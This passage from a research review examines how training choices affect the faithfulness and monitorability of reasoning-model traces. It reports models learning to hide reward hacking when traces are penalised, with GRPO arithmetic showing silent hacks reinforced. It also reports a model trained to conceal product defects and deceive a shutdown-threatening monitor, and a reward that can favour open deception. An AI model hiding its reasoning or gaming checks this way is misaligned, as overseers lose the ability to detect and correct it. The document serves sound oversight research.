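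Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning alone. On types of hint the model had not seen in training, rewriting reached a g-mean of 81%, while reinforcement learning alone levelled off at about 67%. Rewriting also kept the average trace at about its original length, so traces can become more faithful without becoming longer.

The method generalised less well to hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. The g-mean for these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. A model can therefore learn to admit that a professor's advice led it to choose D and still not mention a note that led it to reject B.

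Fu and colleagues used a wider range of influences, including added facts, suggested answers, pressure to underperform and incentives to deceive. They compared three training methods. In the first, the model imitates traces from a copy of itself given extra instructions to explain the influence. In the second, the model writes its own traces, and the instructed copy scores them word by word. The third is reinforcement learning with a reward based on one judgement of the answer and one of the trace.

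The monitorability score rose in all 27 combinations of three models, three training methods and three monitors. With the lower bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor caught, it rose in 26. The gains ranged from 0.01 to 30.5 points on a 100-point scale. All the tests used influences planted in the prompt, and the models were never told to evade the monitor.

Worryingly, the reinforcement learning version can reward deception. A rollout earns 4 points if its answer follows the influence and its trace includes the reason. It loses 2 points if only one of them reflects the influence, and earns 0 if neither does. In the deception tasks, a rollout that openly plans to deceive and then does so earns 4, while one that simply answers honestly earns 0. If a group contains both, GRPO reinforces the deceptive one. A developer could avoid this by using only harmless influences or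 by rewarding honest answers separately.

Rewarding a monitor's accuracy directly has been less successful. MacDermott and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent gains in 2025, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which suggests that a yes-or-no reward gives a model little guidance on how to change its trace.

### Why penalising what a trace says can backfire

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor given a model's reasoning detected reward hacking in coding tasks better than one given only its actions and outputs. But training the model with a penalty for plans to cheat that the monitor detected could teach it to keep hacking and stop revealing it.

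The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this can happen. Suppose eight attempts at a hard coding task include three hacks that the trace describes, one hack that it doesn't mention, and four failures. If every program that passes the tests earns a reward of 1, all four hacks get an advantage of +1.00. Now suppose the developer gives no reward when the trace mentions a hack. The silent hack becomes the only success in the group and its advantage rises to +2.65, so training discourages the open hacks but reinforces the silent one much more strongly than before.

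Honest solutions would weaken this effect. If an easier task produced five honest solutions, one silent hack, one open hack and one failure, the penalty would leave six successes, and the silent hack would get only +0.58. Penalising traces may therefore be most dangerous on tasks the model can rarely solve honestly, although these studies did not vary difficulty and trace penalties together.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that shows the effect. In this run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks left out of the written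 reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who watched only the wording would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

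Rewarding disclosure is safer than penalising bad content, but a model could still learn to produce, in its trace, the kind of admission that a particular simulator or judge looks for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* avoids using a monitor during training, partly so that the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The study leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

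### Indirect pressure from the difficulty mix

A difficulty mix does not reward or penalize the words in a reasoning trace. If a model gets the same credit whether or not its trace mentions a shortcut, it gains nothing by hiding the shortcut. This is the main reason to use the mix, but it also makes the effects hard to control, because training reinforces whatever reasoning happens to accompany correct answers, and the mix only changes which correct answers the model produces.

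This influence can still harm a trace. On problems that a model rarely solves, more of the rewarded traces contain guesses or unsound steps, and on impossible tasks every rewarded trace contains some form of cheating. A token limit makes this worse because it acts as a length penalty that affects hard problems most.

Supervising only a model's outputs can also lead it to obscure its reasoning, including on new tasks, according to a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues cited in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. A developer who adds impossible tasks and penalises cheating in the final program could therefore make the reasoning less transparent without grading it. Rewarding the model for honestly reporting a task's fault, as Shi, Zhao and Song did for unanswerable mathematics, gives it less incentive to hide the fault.

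Some pressures on a model's reasoning come from training text rather than rewards. In another experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, GPT-OSS-120B was trained on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor that would have it shut down for planning to do so. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. The model then denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. A careful difficulty mix would not remove what a model had learned from such text. Training the model to write informative reasoning traces cut denials to 24.5% and raised the share caught to 93.1%.

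Developers add further pressure when they use monitor scores to choose a mix. Suppose a developer trains eight models on different mixes, measures each with the same monitor and keeps the one with the highest score. This favours mixes that suit that monitor, including any that make a model look more open than it is. One choice among eight is much weaker pressure than thousands of training steps that reward high monitor scores, but the pressure grows if the developer repeats the process for every new model. Testing the chosen model with a different monitor and new kinds of hint would show whether the improvement was real.

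The order of training stages may also deserve more attention than the order of problems within a stage. Xiong and colleagues got their best monitorability scores when instruction-following data came after the other subjects, though that run was also longer. Separate stages would let a developer choose the difficulty mix to help the model learn, then train for monitorability. If more reinforcement learning followed, the developer would need to measure the traces' monitorability again.

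### The options compared

The figures in this table come from different models and tests, so they show the direction of each effect better than its relative size.

| What the developer changes | Evidence on length | Evidence on faithfulness or monitorability | Cost in capability | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of problems | No consistent effect at 0.6B to 9B | Not tested | No consistent effect | Effort without benefit |
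| Adaptive difficulty target | Effect on final traces unknown | Not tested | None found; accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.9 points | Repeated training on a narrow set of problems |
| More easy problems | Traces 7–9% longer without them at 4B | g-mean² of 0.39 for easy, 0.36 for mixed and 0.21 for hard only at 1.5B | Small or none at 1.5B | Less progress on hard problems |
| Unanswerable problems, with a reward for saying so | Unknown | Three of four models refused 79–85% of unanswerable word problems | Up to 10 points on one small benchmark | Refusing problems the model could solve |
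| Instruction-following data | Unknown | Peak g-mean² up by 0.08 at 1.5B and 0.09 at 4B | Large at 1.5B if used alone | Traces that mention the prompt more without driving the answer |
| Length penalty | About two-thirds fewer sentences at 120B | Judge's score down by 2–8% | Varies by method | Losing the part an auditor needs |
| Penalty for drift from the starting model | Unknown | Traces described honest work while models hacked | Unknown | False reassurance |
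| Reward for traces that predict the output | Longer on coding tasks, shorter on safety questions | Share of hacks caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4% at 7B | None found on two benchmarks | Gains may not survive further training |
| Training on planted influences | Unknown | Scores rose in all 27 combinations | Unknown | Reinforcement learning version can reward open deception |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Almost unchanged with rewriting | g-mean up by 31 to 48 points at 120B | Usually 1 to 2 points | Little improvement for hints against an answer |
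| Penalty on what the trace says | Unknown | Unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Unknown | Misbehaviour continues out of sight |
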